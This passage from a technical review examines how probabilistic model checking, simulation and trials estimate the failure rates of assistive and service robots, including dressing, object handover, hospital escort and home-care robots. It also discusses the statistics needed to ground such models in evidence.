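The monitor's readings can also matter when the model has no penalty for time, if different speeds suit different users. Suppose users who are fine do better with fast dressing, perhaps because holding up an arm is tiring, so that fast dressing succeeds with probability 0.97 and slow dressing with 0.90. The values for other users stay the same. Dressing then fails 12.0% of the time if the robot always goes slowly, 8.7% if it always goes fast, and 6.3% if it follows the monitor. A perfect monitor would reduce this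 to 5.7%, so misprediction adds 0.6 percentage points to the failure rate.

Even then, the minimum failure probability can hide a bad monitor, because the best policy takes the monitor's error rates into account. Suppose a programmer swaps the two labels, so that the monitor is right about only 5% of users who are fine and 10% of those who are not. If the model includes these accuracies, the minimum is still 6.3%, since the best policy treats "fine" as "not fine" and vice versa. A robot that trusted the labels would fail 14.4% of the time. Better information can never raise the minimum, and worse information can raise it only to the failure probability of the best policy that ignores the monitor, but a robot that acts on bad readings can fail more often than that.

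Which of these cases applies to the published curves depends on the success probabilities for slow and fast dressing, which are in the example's code repository rather than the preprint. If one speed is better for both kinds of user and the model does not penalize time, the minimum does not show the effect of misprediction. An engineer could test the monitor's influence by setting both of its accuracies to 0.5, which makes its readings worthless, and running the analysis again. If the result stays the same, the monitor had no influence on it. To find out how mispredictions affect a particular robot, an engineer would have to fix the policy that the robot uses and vary the accuracies under that policy.

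### An unfinished dressing may be the safer result

The property counts every finished dressing as a success, even if the user was in pain throughout. With the first set of invented values, 100 of every 1,000 users are not fine. A robot that always dresses users slowly starts dressing all 100 and finishes with 70 of them, and these 70 sessions improve its score.

A more careful robot might stop after a "not fine" reading and otherwise dress the user slowly. It would stop in 135 sessions and fail in about 46 others. Counting stops as failures, its failure probability would be 18.1%, compared with 7.5% for the robot that never stops. But it would dress only 10 people who were not fine, instead of 100, or 20 if the monitor's miss rate doubled.

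One could measure this directly by adding a state for "dressing a user who is not fine" to the model and querying the probability of entering it. This would not be the probability of injury, since many of these users would come to no harm and some who were fine at the start might be hurt. But it would rise if the monitor missed more users in trouble, whereas the minimum probability of an unfinished dressing would not necessarily rise.

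## Simulation, trials and deployment: handover, hospital and home care

The two dressing studies calculated results from their models but did not test them on a robot. The dressing trials by Hao and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues measured how often a learned controller succeeded, without a model checker's prediction for comparison. Both kinds of evidence exist for a simpler task, in which a robot hands a person an object. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) checked one handover by probabilistic model checking, in simulation and in trials with volunteers, then investigated why the results differed.

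### One handover, three methods

The robot, BERT 2, is a humanoid upper body that helps a person assemble a table. In the handover, it picks up an object such as a table leg, holds it out and announces it is ready. The person says they are ready too, looks at the object and pulls it gently. For a moment both hold the same object, often with their hands less than 10 centimetres apart, though the robot does not have to touch the person's body.

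BERT 2 has to infer whether the person is ready, and it uses three yes-or-no conditions:

- **Gaze:** a motion-tracking system estimates from the position of the head whether the person is looking at the object.
- **Pressure:** a change in the position of the robot's fingers indicates that the person is taking the weight.
- **Location:** the motion tracker determines whether the person's hand is on the object.

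The robot should let go only if all three conditions hold. The main requirement was a success rate of at least 95% for a hypothetical factory, or 60% for a research laboratory.

Webster and colleagues wrote about 300 lines of PRISM code describing a probabilistic timed automaton, an MDP with clocks. The modelled person always cooperates and never loses interest. The team had no measurements of the sensors' accuracy, so it assumed each was right 95% of the time. The simulation ran the real robot's control code, with a simplified head and hand in place of the person. In the trials, ten volunteers each took the object ten times.

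The table gives the success rates in the order in which the researchers obtained them.

| Step | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| PRISM, with guessed sensor accuracy | 99.9995% |
| Simulation, with default physical properties | 80 of 100 |
| Trials with volunteers | 88 of 100 |
| Simulation, adjusted to match the trials | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| PRISM, with sensor error rates from the trials | 99.9995% |
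| PRISM, with one answer per sensor per handover | 90.0% |
| PRISM, with dropped objects added | 88.2% |
| PRISM, with software crashes added | 88.0% |

### What the disagreements corrected

The first PRISM result was so high because the modelled robot could keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds. If errors are independent and each of three sensors is right 95% of the time, all three are right in about 86% of rounds. The probability of seven failed rounds in a row is then about one in 800,000.

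The simulation showed that the object could fall from the robot's hand, a failure that the PRISM model had left out. It also exposed a flaw in how the team had programmed the requirement. The check started only after the sensors had reported that the person was ready, so an object that fell earlier would never have counted as a failed handover. Webster and colleagues changed the check to start when the robot grasps the object.

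The simulator exaggerated this problem, however. All 20 of its failures were dropped objects, whereas the real robot dropped the object in only 3 of 100 separate grasping tests. Of the 12 failures with volunteers, two were dropped objects and ten were mispredictions, in which the person was ready but the robot did not recognise it. The simulated success rate of 80% was fairly close to the 88% with volunteers, even though the failures mostly had different causes. The difference matters for safety because a dropped table leg can land on someone's foot, while a robot that does not let go could unbalance a frail person who keeps pulling.

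Seven of the mispredictions came from the pressure sensor, all when the volunteer pulled more gently than usual. The other three occurred when the motion tracker briefly lost the object. To reproduce these errors, the researchers used trial and error to lower the simulator's weakest pull from 5 newtons to 1 newton, and made the tracker misplace the object in 3.1% of readings.

Adding the measured error rates to the PRISM model made almost no difference at first. The researchers had counted errors per handover, but the model applied the rates to each reading, and the robot could read again. When they changed the model so that each sensor gives a single answer per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. This version also better fits the main cause of the errors, which is gentle pulling. Someone who pulls gently will probably do so throughout the handover, so a second reading would tend to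 repeat the first, as in the earlier example of a sleeve covering the wearer's face.

### A close fit to the same trials

The final results of 88.0%, 87.8% and 88% look like strong agreement, but PRISM's last figure is simply a product of four numbers:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The first three are the rates at which the pressure sensor, the location sensor and the gripper worked in the trials with volunteers, which also produced the 88%. The researchers also adjusted the simulator to fit these trials, so the agreement shows that both models can reproduce the trials but not that either can predict new ones. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the match slightly overstates the simulator's accuracy, because individual failure rates differ more than the total does. They also note that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate.

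The fourth number comes from the simulator. In one of its 500 runs, the control code crashed because it could not connect to the motion planner in time and had no way to handle the failure. No crash occurred in the trials, so it was partly luck that adding one brought PRISM's result from 88.2% to 88.0%. Finding the crash was still useful. The load on the simulation computer might have caused it, but further trials could not have completely ruled out the same crash on the real robot.

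The researchers obtained the first PRISM and simulation results before any volunteer took part, so both were real predictions. The PRISM result met the 95% requirement, and anyone relying on that model would have approved the robot for the factory. The simulation result fell short of the requirement, and the volunteers' result of 88% supported it.

A harder test of the corrected models would be to predict the success rate for a new group, most obviously the people assistive robots are meant to help, and then run the trials. All ten volunteers were adults without a disability that would affect the task, and eight studied or worked in robotics. Each had practised until they succeeded three times in a row, yet their results still ranged from six to ten successes out of ten. Gentle pulls caused most of the failures, so people with weak hands might well have more trouble, but the trials don't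 show how much more.

### Letting go too soon

Webster and colleagues also checked several requirements that are closer to safety. They did not try to reconcile these results across the three methods.

| Requirement | PRISM | Simulation | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hand over the object if the person is not ready | Probability 1 | 53 of 53 | No cases |
| Hand over the object if the person is ready | Probability 0.88 | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
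| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | Not in the model | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| Start at restricted speed | Not in the model | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Move the hand at under 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | Not in the model | No cases | 90 of 90 |

The first row would matter most if the object were a cup of hot tea. None of the three methods behind its seemingly reassuring results tested whether the robot might wrongly conclude that the person was ready. Every volunteer was ready in every trial, so the trials could not reveal this error. The researchers then set its rate to zero in PRISM because they had never observed it, and the modelled person was always ready too. The simulation check defined "ready" by the sensors' own readings, so it tested whether the software followed the sensors and would have passed a robot whose sensors were wrong. The same definition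 explains the second row, where the simulated robot passed every time but the real one failed in ten trials.

The robot also exceeded its starting speed limit. The paper gives 20 violations in 98 trials in its results table but 78 in its text. The smaller number fits better with the text's description of the robot doing this "occasionally". Webster and colleagues recommend adding a speed limit when the robot resets, to avoid dangerous collisions. PRISM could not have found this problem because the model contained no speeds or distances. The speed and distance measurements in the trials came from the robot's own sensors, and the researchers advise using independent sensors in practice.

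### Patients who tire and change their minds

A group at the Polytechnic University of Milan has studied longer tasks, in which a wheeled robot leads patients to a waiting room, follows doctors and carries their equipment. The robot does not touch anyone in the missions the group deployed, although a person may take an item from it. The main difficulty is that patients get tired, stop without warning or ignore instructions.

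A Markov chain moves in separate steps, whereas fatigue builds up gradually. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*, therefore use hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton has a short list of states, such as "walking" and "resting", and each state has equations for the quantities that change continuously while the system is in it. Let F be a person's fatigue, from 0 when fully rested to 1 when exhausted, and let F₀ be its value when the current state begins. Then after a time t:

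- walking: F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt)
- resting: F(t) = F₀e^(−μt)

Here λ determines how quickly the person tires, and μ how quickly they recover. In an invented example, a rested patient reaches a fatigue of 0.20 after walking for 100 seconds. After another 100 seconds of walking, fatigue is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. If μ is 0.005 per second, resting for 100 seconds then lowers it to about 0.22.

The automata also include chance. A person may stop or set off unprompted, and a later version of the model draws the rates of fatigue and recovery at random from distributions that depend on age and health. A controller called the orchestrator tells the robot and the people when to move, and tells people to rest when their fatigue is too high. The mission succeeds when the robot has served everyone, and fails if the battery runs out or someone's fatigue reaches 1.

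Exploring every possible course of such a model would be impractical, so the group uses statistical model checking, which simulates a formal model many times to estimate a probability with a stated statistical error. In each run, the group's tool, Uppaal, draws the random values and choices and checks whether the mission succeeds within a time limit. It repeats this until the margin of error is at most ±0.05.

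Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications*, needed between 29 and 395 runs for each estimate in their simplest missions. If every run succeeds, the tool stops after 29 and reports 0.95 ± 0.05. The 0.95 is the midpoint of the range from 0.90 to 1, not the share of runs that succeeded.

### A real robot with virtual patients

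Lestingi and colleagues compared these estimates with 337 runs of a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The people were virtual, and the robot responded to their simulated positions. The work took about 64 hours, including recharging. In one mission, the robot led a young, healthy person from an office to a cupboard, and in another it followed an elderly, sick person along the same route.

| Mission | Time limit | Estimated success | Observed success |
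|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the healthy person | 75 s | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| | 50 s | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| | 40 s | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| | 34 s | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Following the sick person | 42 s | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| | 35 s | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The largest difference, 6.7 percentage points, is well within the combined margins of error. In a third mission, the robot started with enough charge for two and a half minutes but needed three and a half to reach the charger. The model predicted that the robot would certainly fail, and all 107 runs failed.

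These predictions are better than PRISM's first attempt at the handover, but they were tested only on the robot's half of the interaction, because the scripts that controlled the virtual people came from the same automata that produced the estimates. If real patients stop twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate and the simulated deployment will be wrong in the same way and will still agree. Lestingi and colleagues say that the results do not conclusively prove that the model describes people accurately, and that trials with real people have not yet been done.

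The comparison is more informative about the robot, especially its battery. The researchers fitted the battery equations to three full discharge and recharge cycles, then used them to predict a fourth cycle that had been left out of the fitting. The largest error was 0.54%.

The researchers also tried three longer missions with doctors and patients. They ran each only about five times on the robot, so the observed rates are very rough. One rate is given as 0.50, which is impossible with five runs, so the paper must be wrong about either the rate or the number of runs. The missions still show how a designer might use the method. In one, the model predicted that an elderly patient's fatigue would peak at about 0.60. When the researchers had the robot fetch this patient first, leaving more time to rest before the final walk, the predicted peak fell to 0.38.

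### When people do more than the model allows

In *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior*, Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi tested the human part of the model more thoroughly. Their first model included only standing and walking. They then had the simulated people also sit down, run, carry loads and spend time in rooms that were too hot or too cold, as real patients and staff do.

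An algorithm learned a new model from 5,407 simulated runs of one mission. It looked for a known equation that fit the change in fatigue after each sequence of actions, then used a statistical test to check whether the rate of change matched a state already in the model. For example, people recover faster sitting than standing, so "sitting" became a new state. The learned model had five times as many states for human behaviour as the original.

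The researchers tested both models in 500 runs across five other missions. Three missions used a real robot, and two were entirely simulated. A human operator chose the virtual people's actions, and the fatigue data came from physical trials. The table shows the results for the longest time limit in each mission.

| Mission | First model | Learned model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor and one patient, 600 s | 95% | 79% | 74% |
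| One doctor and one patient, 580 s | 95% | 75% | 81% |
| Two doctors and two patients, 1,500 s | 94% | 74% | 80% |
| Two robots, first outcome, 1,200 s | 95% | 85% | 89% |
| Two robots, second outcome, 1,200 s | 91% | 81% | 80% |

For the first mission in the table, the original estimate was 95%, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, but the observed rate was 74%. The margin covers only chance variation between simulated runs. More runs would have narrowed the margin but not brought the estimate closer to 74%, because the model left out much of what people did.

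The learned model was within six percentage points in all five missions, none of which had contributed to the learning, so this is a stronger result than the final agreement in the handover study. However, the researchers chose the virtual people's range of actions and used the same range in the learning and test runs. Real patients may act outside that range, for example by turning back for a forgotten bag.

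The first model also underestimated fatigue. In the two missions with one doctor and one patient, it predicted that the patient's fatigue would peak at 20% and 22% of the maximum, but the observed peaks were 31% and 34%. The learned model overestimated the peaks, at 38% and 41%. Its errors are safer because a designer who relied on it would plan too much rest for the patient instead of too little.

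### Human errors with invented rates

Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues (2023) added several kinds of mistakes and mishaps to the model in *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios*. People may ignore an instruction, start or stop at the wrong time, take too long, or return to normal speed when the robot has asked them to be careful. They may also faint or have a similar accident, which becomes more likely as they tire. Designers can give each person a profile such as "inattentive", "busy" or "inexperienced", which makes certain errors more or less likely.

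In a mission with one doctor and one patient, the estimated probability of success within 700 seconds was about 80% with ordinary error rates. It dropped to about 55% if the patient was inattentive and to 25% if the patient was prone to accidents. Each estimate has a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

These numbers were not checked against anything outside the model. Lestingi and colleagues say they chose the error rates arbitrarily because they lacked data, and that they wanted to illustrate the method rather than assess its accuracy. The choice of rates affects the comparisons between profiles as well as the percentages. Accidents appear to matter more than inattention, but different rates could reverse that order.

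Some of the findings depend less on the exact rates. Doctors' inexperience hardly affected the missions in which they led the robot around the building. In the model, a healthy adult walks at about 1.4 metres per second and the robot's top speed is 0.26, so the doctor is seldom close enough to the robot to trigger a safety measure and then violate it. In an emergency mission where a doctor and the robot worked side by side to give a patient medication, inexperience reduced the probability of success by more than 70%. A hospital could reasonably conclude that staff need more training for tasks at close range, even if it doubts the 70% figure. This mission is also the closest the group has come to studying physical assistance, but it has only been modelled.

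### Service robots with computed guarantees

In the hospital studies, the designers choose the robot's mission and then estimate how likely it is to succeed. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) describes software that chooses the policy and calculates its probability of success at the same time. The robots move around buildings and do tasks such as checking offices for security. They may have to wait for someone to open a door, but they do not touch people.

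The model is an MDP based on a map of important locations. Each connection between two locations has a probability that the robot will get through and an expected travel time. These numbers come from separate models of how the environment changes over the day, and the robot can improve them as it gains experience of the building. A corridor that is easy to use at seven in the morning may be blocked at lunchtime, so the policy depends on when the robot sets out.

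Engineers write the task in a temporal logic. A poster by Lacerda and colleagues includes this example:

((¬v0) U v1) ∧ ((¬v0) U v6) ∧ ((¬v0) U v18)

This means the robot must visit locations 1, 6 and 18 and must not enter location 0 until it has reached all three. The logic covers only tasks that the robot can complete in a finite number of steps.

Many such tasks have no policy that is certain to succeed, because a door may be locked. Every policy then has an infinite expected time to success, as in the retry example, so minimizing it does not help to choose between them. Lacerda and colleagues instead rank three aims in order of priority: maximize the probability of completing the whole task, complete as much of it as possible, and minimize the expected time.

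An invented example shows why the second aim is needed. Suppose a robot has to check three offices, whose doors are open with independent probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Its probability of completing the task is at most 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If completing the task were its only aim, the robot could give up as soon as it found one door locked. With the second aim, it tries the others too and checks 2.2 offices on average.

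Lacerda and colleagues used this method on a robot that performed service tasks in an office environment for long periods. The deployment shows that a robot can plan in this way in a building full of people. Testing the guarantees would require comparing predicted and observed success rates on journeys that had not contributed to the navigation data. If the predicted success probability were 0.9 for each of 200 tasks, the robot should complete about 180 of them. Even then, the guarantee would cover task failure but not collisions with people, unless both the task specification and the model included them.

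### Hand-washing and home care without outside checks

Ma (2008), in *Modelling with PRISM of Intelligent System*, analysed a simplified version of COACH, a system that guides people with dementia through washing their hands without touching them. The PRISM model tracks the user's hand position, whether the water is running and which step the user has reached. It distinguishes users by their awareness of the task and how well they respond to guidance. Ma used an MDP to find the best policy for each type of user, and a DTMC to examine simpler rules for when the system should step in. The thesis also proposes a similar guidance system for dressing and calculates the probability that a user will end up in an undesirable step. These calculations help compare policies for the modelled users, but they are not evidence of how often a person with dementia would finish washing.

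Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks*, present a planner for a mobile robot that patrols a home and checks on a frail person, again without touching them. The planner assumes that the person will take the shortest path to their destination, and it treats the connections along that path as riskier for the robot. In one example, the predicted path reduced the robot's chance of completing its planned route from 97% to 40%, so the planner chose a detour with a chance of about 96%. PRISM calculates these probabilities while the robot is operating. The researchers also varied how unpredictably the person moved, and simulated 25,000 missions at each of 11 levels. The success rate fell from 99.8% with a fully predictable person to about 88.5% with the least predictable one. With so many runs, the statistical error is tiny, but the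 researchers chose the levels of unpredictability rather than measuring them in a home. Mispredicting the person's path also lowers the success rate only if it stops the robot from finishing. A mission fails if the robot waits for ten steps in a row, even if it is waiting to let the person pass safely.

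## Statistical evidence: estimating the probabilities in the model

The designers of the home-care planner chose how unpredictably the simulated person would move, and the published dressing formulas use illustrative numbers. A safety case for a working robot needs probabilities supported by evidence. Engineers can estimate these from trials, a classifier's test set, the robot's logs or expert judgment. A robot does not log a snag it fails to notice, so a person or a second sensor must also watch for snags to measure how often the robot misses them.

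The simplest way to estimate the model's probabilities is to count transitions in repeated runs. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang built a DTMC of a wheeled robot that avoids obstacles. Its states represent the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, with a separate state for a catastrophic failure. They ran the trained controller many times, counted the moves between states and divided each count by the total number of moves out of the same state. They used enough runs for the results to stabilise, and cited a method for calculating confidence intervals but did not apply it. Stable results can mislead when failures are rare, because if no run includes a crash, the estimated probability of a crash is zero, the model checker also returns zero, and further crash-free runs do not change either result.

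### Trials without a failure

If a safeguard fails with probability *p*, the chance that it works in all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^n. When it does work in all of them, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. With 29 trials and *p* = 0.1, the chance is 0.047, so 29 trials without a failure support the claim that *p* is below 10% at 95% confidence. Showing that *p* is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of trials.

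| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Safety standards use similar bands. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) cites IEC 61508, in which the lowest safety integrity level covers functions that fail 1% to 10% of the times they are needed, and the next level covers 0.1% to 1%. Showing that a function meets the next level up therefore takes ten times as many trials without a failure.

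The arithmetic assumes independent trials, but repeated trials with the same person are not independent. Suppose a certain kind of snag never appeared in 264 dressings of 12 people, the size of the study by Hao and colleagues. If the trials were independent, the upper bound on the snag's probability would be 1.1%. But each person would have been dressed 22 times, and an elbow that bends easily the first time will probably bend easily the other 21. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's trials, the usual correction divides 264 by 1 + 21 × 0.2, which leaves the equivalent of 51 independent trials and raises the bound to 5.7%. Recruiting more people would therefore lower the bound more than dressing the same people again.

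### Carrying the uncertainty into the result

A small error in an input can cause a large error in the verified result. In the snag formula published by Rafiq and colleagues, p2 is the chance of a detected snag in each step. With p3 = 0.1, lowering p2 from 0.90 to 0.85 means the robot detects 94% of snags instead of all of them. This more than triples the probability of undetected escalation, from about 0.087 to 0.29.

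An interval Markov chain includes this uncertainty in the model by giving each uncertain transition a range. The model checker then looks for the worst case, choosing from the ranges any probabilities that add up to 1. For a failure probability, the reachability equation becomes

x(s) = max Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

where the maximum is over the permitted choices of P. Parker (2025), in *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty*, explains how to get the ranges from data. If a robot has left a state *N* times, the range around each observed proportion is ± ε, with

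ε = √(ln(2/γ) / 2N)

where γ is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside the range. In Parker's illustration, 210 moves out of 1,000 lead to one state and 790 to another. With γ = 0.05, the first probability is 0.21 ± 0.043.

To estimate p2 to within ± 0.05 in this way, an engineer would need 738 observed steps. If the estimate were 0.85, the range would be 0.80 to 0.90, and the probability of undetected escalation could be anywhere from 0.087 to 0.43. These data would not be enough to determine whether the robot meets a requirement of at most 0.2. The correct report would be that the robot's probability of undetected escalation is at most 0.43, with 95% confidence, meaning that the method gives a valid bound 95% of the time.

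With several ranges, the engineer has to divide the 5% among them. If there are ten and each gets 0.5%, the number of observations needed for ± 0.05 rises from 738 to 1,199 per state. The formula also requires more observations than necessary for rare events, because it gives the same margin whether the event occurs half the time or never. A margin of 0.01 takes 18,445 observations, whereas the exact calculation needs only 299 if none contains a failure. For a rare protective failure, an engineer should use the exact bound as the top of the range.

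An interval chain ignores the dependencies that a parametric chain can express, so its worst case may combine values that never occur together. Parker notes that this simplification makes the calculation tractable. The extra combinations can only raise the bound, so the error is conservative, but it might lead a designer to reject an acceptable robot.

### Starting from expert opinion

Bayesian methods combine data with a prior, which describes what experts believed before seeing the data. This can reduce the number of trials needed, but the result depends on the experts' beliefs. Zhao and colleagues limit this dependence by using many priors at once and passing the resulting ranges to a model checker. They estimate transition rates rather than probabilities because their models are continuous-time Markov chains.

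For events that happen regularly, an expert supplies an expected rate λ₀ and a time t₀ that shows how much observation the opinion is worth. After *n* events in a time *t*, the new estimate is

(t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t)

Suppose experts expect between 0.02 and 0.10 snags per minute of dressing, and their opinion is given the weight of 20 to 40 minutes of data. If four snags then occur in 100 minutes, the estimated rate ranges from 0.034 to 0.057 per minute, depending on the expected rate and weight used. This range is narrow because it reflects only differences in expert opinion, not sampling error. Four snags in 100 minutes give a 95% confidence interval of 0.011 to 0.102 per minute, so treating 0.057 as an upper limit on the true rate would be overconfident.

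For events that have never happened, Zhao and colleagues ask experts for even less information. The experts state how likely the rate is to fall in each of a few bands, and the method finds the highest and lowest estimates over every prior that fits. Suppose they are 90% sure that serious incidents occur less than once per 1,000 hours and have no opinion on how the other 10% is spread over higher rates. After 100 hours without an incident, the highest estimate is 1.4 per 1,000 hours, whereas the data alone would support only a 95% upper bound of 30 per 1,000 hours. Most of the assurance comes from the experts' 90%, which a safety case would have to justify. More operating time adds little, since the highest estimate is still 1.04 per 1,000 hours after 1,000 hours without an incident and can never fall below 1.

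Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated underwater robot that inspects and cleans six chains anchoring floating wind turbines. The robot had to clean as many chains as possible while keeping the probability of catastrophic damage at or below 5% and having enough energy to finish. Before each cleaning attempt, it updated its estimates and checked every plan that included the current chain. At the third chain, all eight plans met the limits, but only seven did after one failed attempt and five after a second. The third attempt succeeded. By the time the robot reached the last chain, it had cleaned three, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning.

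The robot became more cautious as the evidence got worse, which is what a designer would want. But this was one simulated run, and researchers would need many runs, with rates they had set themselves, to find out whether the ranges contain the true rates. Zhao and colleagues consider their approach better than confidence intervals because it can use prior knowledge. That is an advantage when the knowledge is good, as it may be for a pump or a battery with years of records, but nobody has such records for a robot that dresses frail people.

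### How the dressing robot updates its estimates

The dressing controller designed by Rafiq and colleagues also mixes a prior with observations, but gives recent observations more weight. After *k* observations, its estimate of a transition probability is

c/(c + k) · p₀ + k/(c + k) · (weighted average of the observations)

Here p₀ is the prior estimate and *c* is its strength. Each observation has the value 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and its weight is α^(−age), where α is the ageing factor. If α is 1.2 per observation, each observation has 1.2 times the weight of the one before it.

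In an invented case, the prior is 0.05, the prior strength is 10 and the robot has made 90 observations without a snag. The weighted average of the observations is zero, so the estimate is 10/100 × 0.05 = 0.005. This estimate rests on less evidence than the count of 90 suggests, because the robot's method gives little weight to most of the observations. The weights add up to 6 and their squares to 3.27, so the standard formula gives an effective number of observations of 6²/3.27, or about 11. With 11 observations and no snags, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a snag is about 0.24.

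Without ageing, all 90 observations would count fully and the upper bound would be 0.033, but the estimate would still be 0.005. The robot therefore uses the same number in its formulas whether the evidence is strong or weak. This happens because *k* in the update rule keeps growing, which reduces the prior's influence, while the weighted data remain equivalent to about 11 observations. Replacing *k* with 11 would give an estimate of 0.024. A more cautious controller would also use the upper bound in the formulas.

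Ageing lets the estimate respond to changes, such as a user tiring or a new coat fitting badly. If the 91st observation is a snag, the estimate jumps from 0.005 to 0.155, then falls to 0.029 after ten more observations without one. The designer has to trade this quick reaction against the strength of the evidence. With an ageing factor of 1.2, the upper bound cannot fall below 0.24, however many observations pass without a snag. To support a claim of "below 1%", the factor would have to be about 1.007 or less, and the robot would then react much more slowly.

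### Classifier errors in a Markov model

All these estimates require that somebody can see which transition occurred. Misprediction is harder to count because the robot does not know the person's true state. Developers therefore run the classifier on a test set in which people have labelled the true states, and tabulate those states against the classifier's outputs in a confusion matrix. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) turned such matrices into Markov chains, one for each true state of the environment.

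Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, went further and used the errors to design the controller. Their main example is a mobile robot that may collide with another moving machine. At each waypoint, a neural network classifies the robot as on a collision course or not, and the controller decides whether to wait. A separate check flags an output as reliable if the network's confidence, after calibration, is at least 0.8. Their test set of 49,000 cases gives these results:

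| True state | Flagged, right | Flagged, wrong | Not flagged, right | Not flagged, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course (5,621 cases) | 41% | 3% | 50% | 6% |
| Not on a collision course (43,379 cases) | 58% | 3% | 20% | 19% |

The method starts with a Markov chain in which the robot always detects the true state correctly. Wherever the robot observes its surroundings, the method splits the transition into four, one for each column of the table. Each new transition's probability is the original probability multiplied by the percentage in that column and the row for the true state. The controller's choices can depend on the output and the flag but not on the true state. A model checker can then calculate the probability of a collision, taking detection errors into account.

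Each row has to add up to 100%. The paper's general formula ensures this, but its worked example divides by the number of cases with the same flag, which gives 93% (the network's accuracy on flagged cases) instead of 41% for the first entry. If an engineer copied these numbers into the chain, each row would add up to 200%.

The network is right in 91% of cases on a collision course and 78% of the others. As with the dressing monitor, these separate accuracies can still be used when the proportion of each state changes. In the test set, where 11% of cases are collision courses, 0.7% of the flagged "no collision" outputs are wrong. If 25% of cases were collision courses, as the robot's model assumes, 1.8% of those outputs would be wrong.

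Calinescu and colleagues required a collision-free journey with probability at least 0.9. For comparison, they designed controllers on the assumption that the network is always right, and these controllers did not perform as predicted. In a second application, which decides when to alert the driver of a partly automated car, none of the controllers designed this way met the requirements. They evaluated the controllers in simulation, though the driver data came from a study with people in a driving simulator.

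For a monitor that judges whether a person is fine during dressing, the hardest probabilities to estimate would be those for cases where the person is not fine. Suppose the developers have 100 such cases and the monitor misses ten. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 5% to 18%, so the model needs a range for this probability instead of a single value. The cases must also resemble real use. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) assumes representative test data for every true state, which is reasonable for an aircraft or a vehicle because a team can put it in each position and photograph it. Representative data is much harder to collect for frail people losing their balance in a half-fastened coat, and actors may not lose their balance in the same way.

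### New users, new software and repeated errors

An average error rate can hide a group for whom the classifier works badly. If a monitor misses 5% of problems among younger users and 30% among older ones, and nine out of ten people in the test set are younger, its overall miss rate is 7.5%. In a care home where all the users are older, it would be 30%. The developers could measure each group separately, but each would need its own sample. Lighting has a similar effect, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates a separate error model for each environmental condition. With two groups of users and four kinds of lighting, the developers would need eight sets of 299 error-free cases, or 2,392 in all, to claim an error rate below 1% for each combination.

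Conditions also change after testing. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer that then has to work in snow. Their guarantees hold only for the conditions that the test data represent, so they suggest monitoring the robot in use and repeating the analysis with new data when conditions change. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) presents a method for monitoring neural perception using a limited window of data. Like a high ageing factor, a short window reveals change quickly but contains little evidence about rare errors.

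A software update can change the error rates. A team that has kept its labelled images can run the new classifier on them in an afternoon. It cannot replay the physical trials, because the person will react differently if the robot pulls at a different moment. The counter *k* in the dressing controller should also restart after an update. Otherwise, the old version's failure-free record will keep outweighing the prior for the new version.

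Even with the right error rates, the model can be wrong about how errors combine. The chain built by Calinescu and colleagues draws a new output each time the robot looks, so successive errors are independent given the true state. If a monitor misses a problem with probability 0.1, two misses in a row then have probability 0.01. That probability rises to 0.1 if the misses always coincide, as in the earlier example of the covered face. In general, it is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two errors, so even a modest correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the probability to 0.028.

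A confusion matrix can't be used to estimate ρ because it counts each case separately. The developers would have to record pairs of readings from the same person, taken as far apart as the robot would take them. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss probability is below 0.02, they would need 149 pairs without a double miss, all from people who were in trouble. Until they have such data, 0.1 is the safe value to use in the model.

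### Asking when the prediction is uncertain

Another way to deal with misprediction is to fix an acceptable error rate in advance and let the robot ask for help as often as it needs to. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) does this for robots that have to guess a person's intentions. The predictor scores each possible intention, and the robot keeps those that score above a threshold. If they all call for the same action, the robot carries it out. If they call for different actions, it asks the person, and if no intention scores above the threshold, it stops. For example, a dressing robot would ask if it could not tell whether someone was reaching for the sleeve or for a glass of water.

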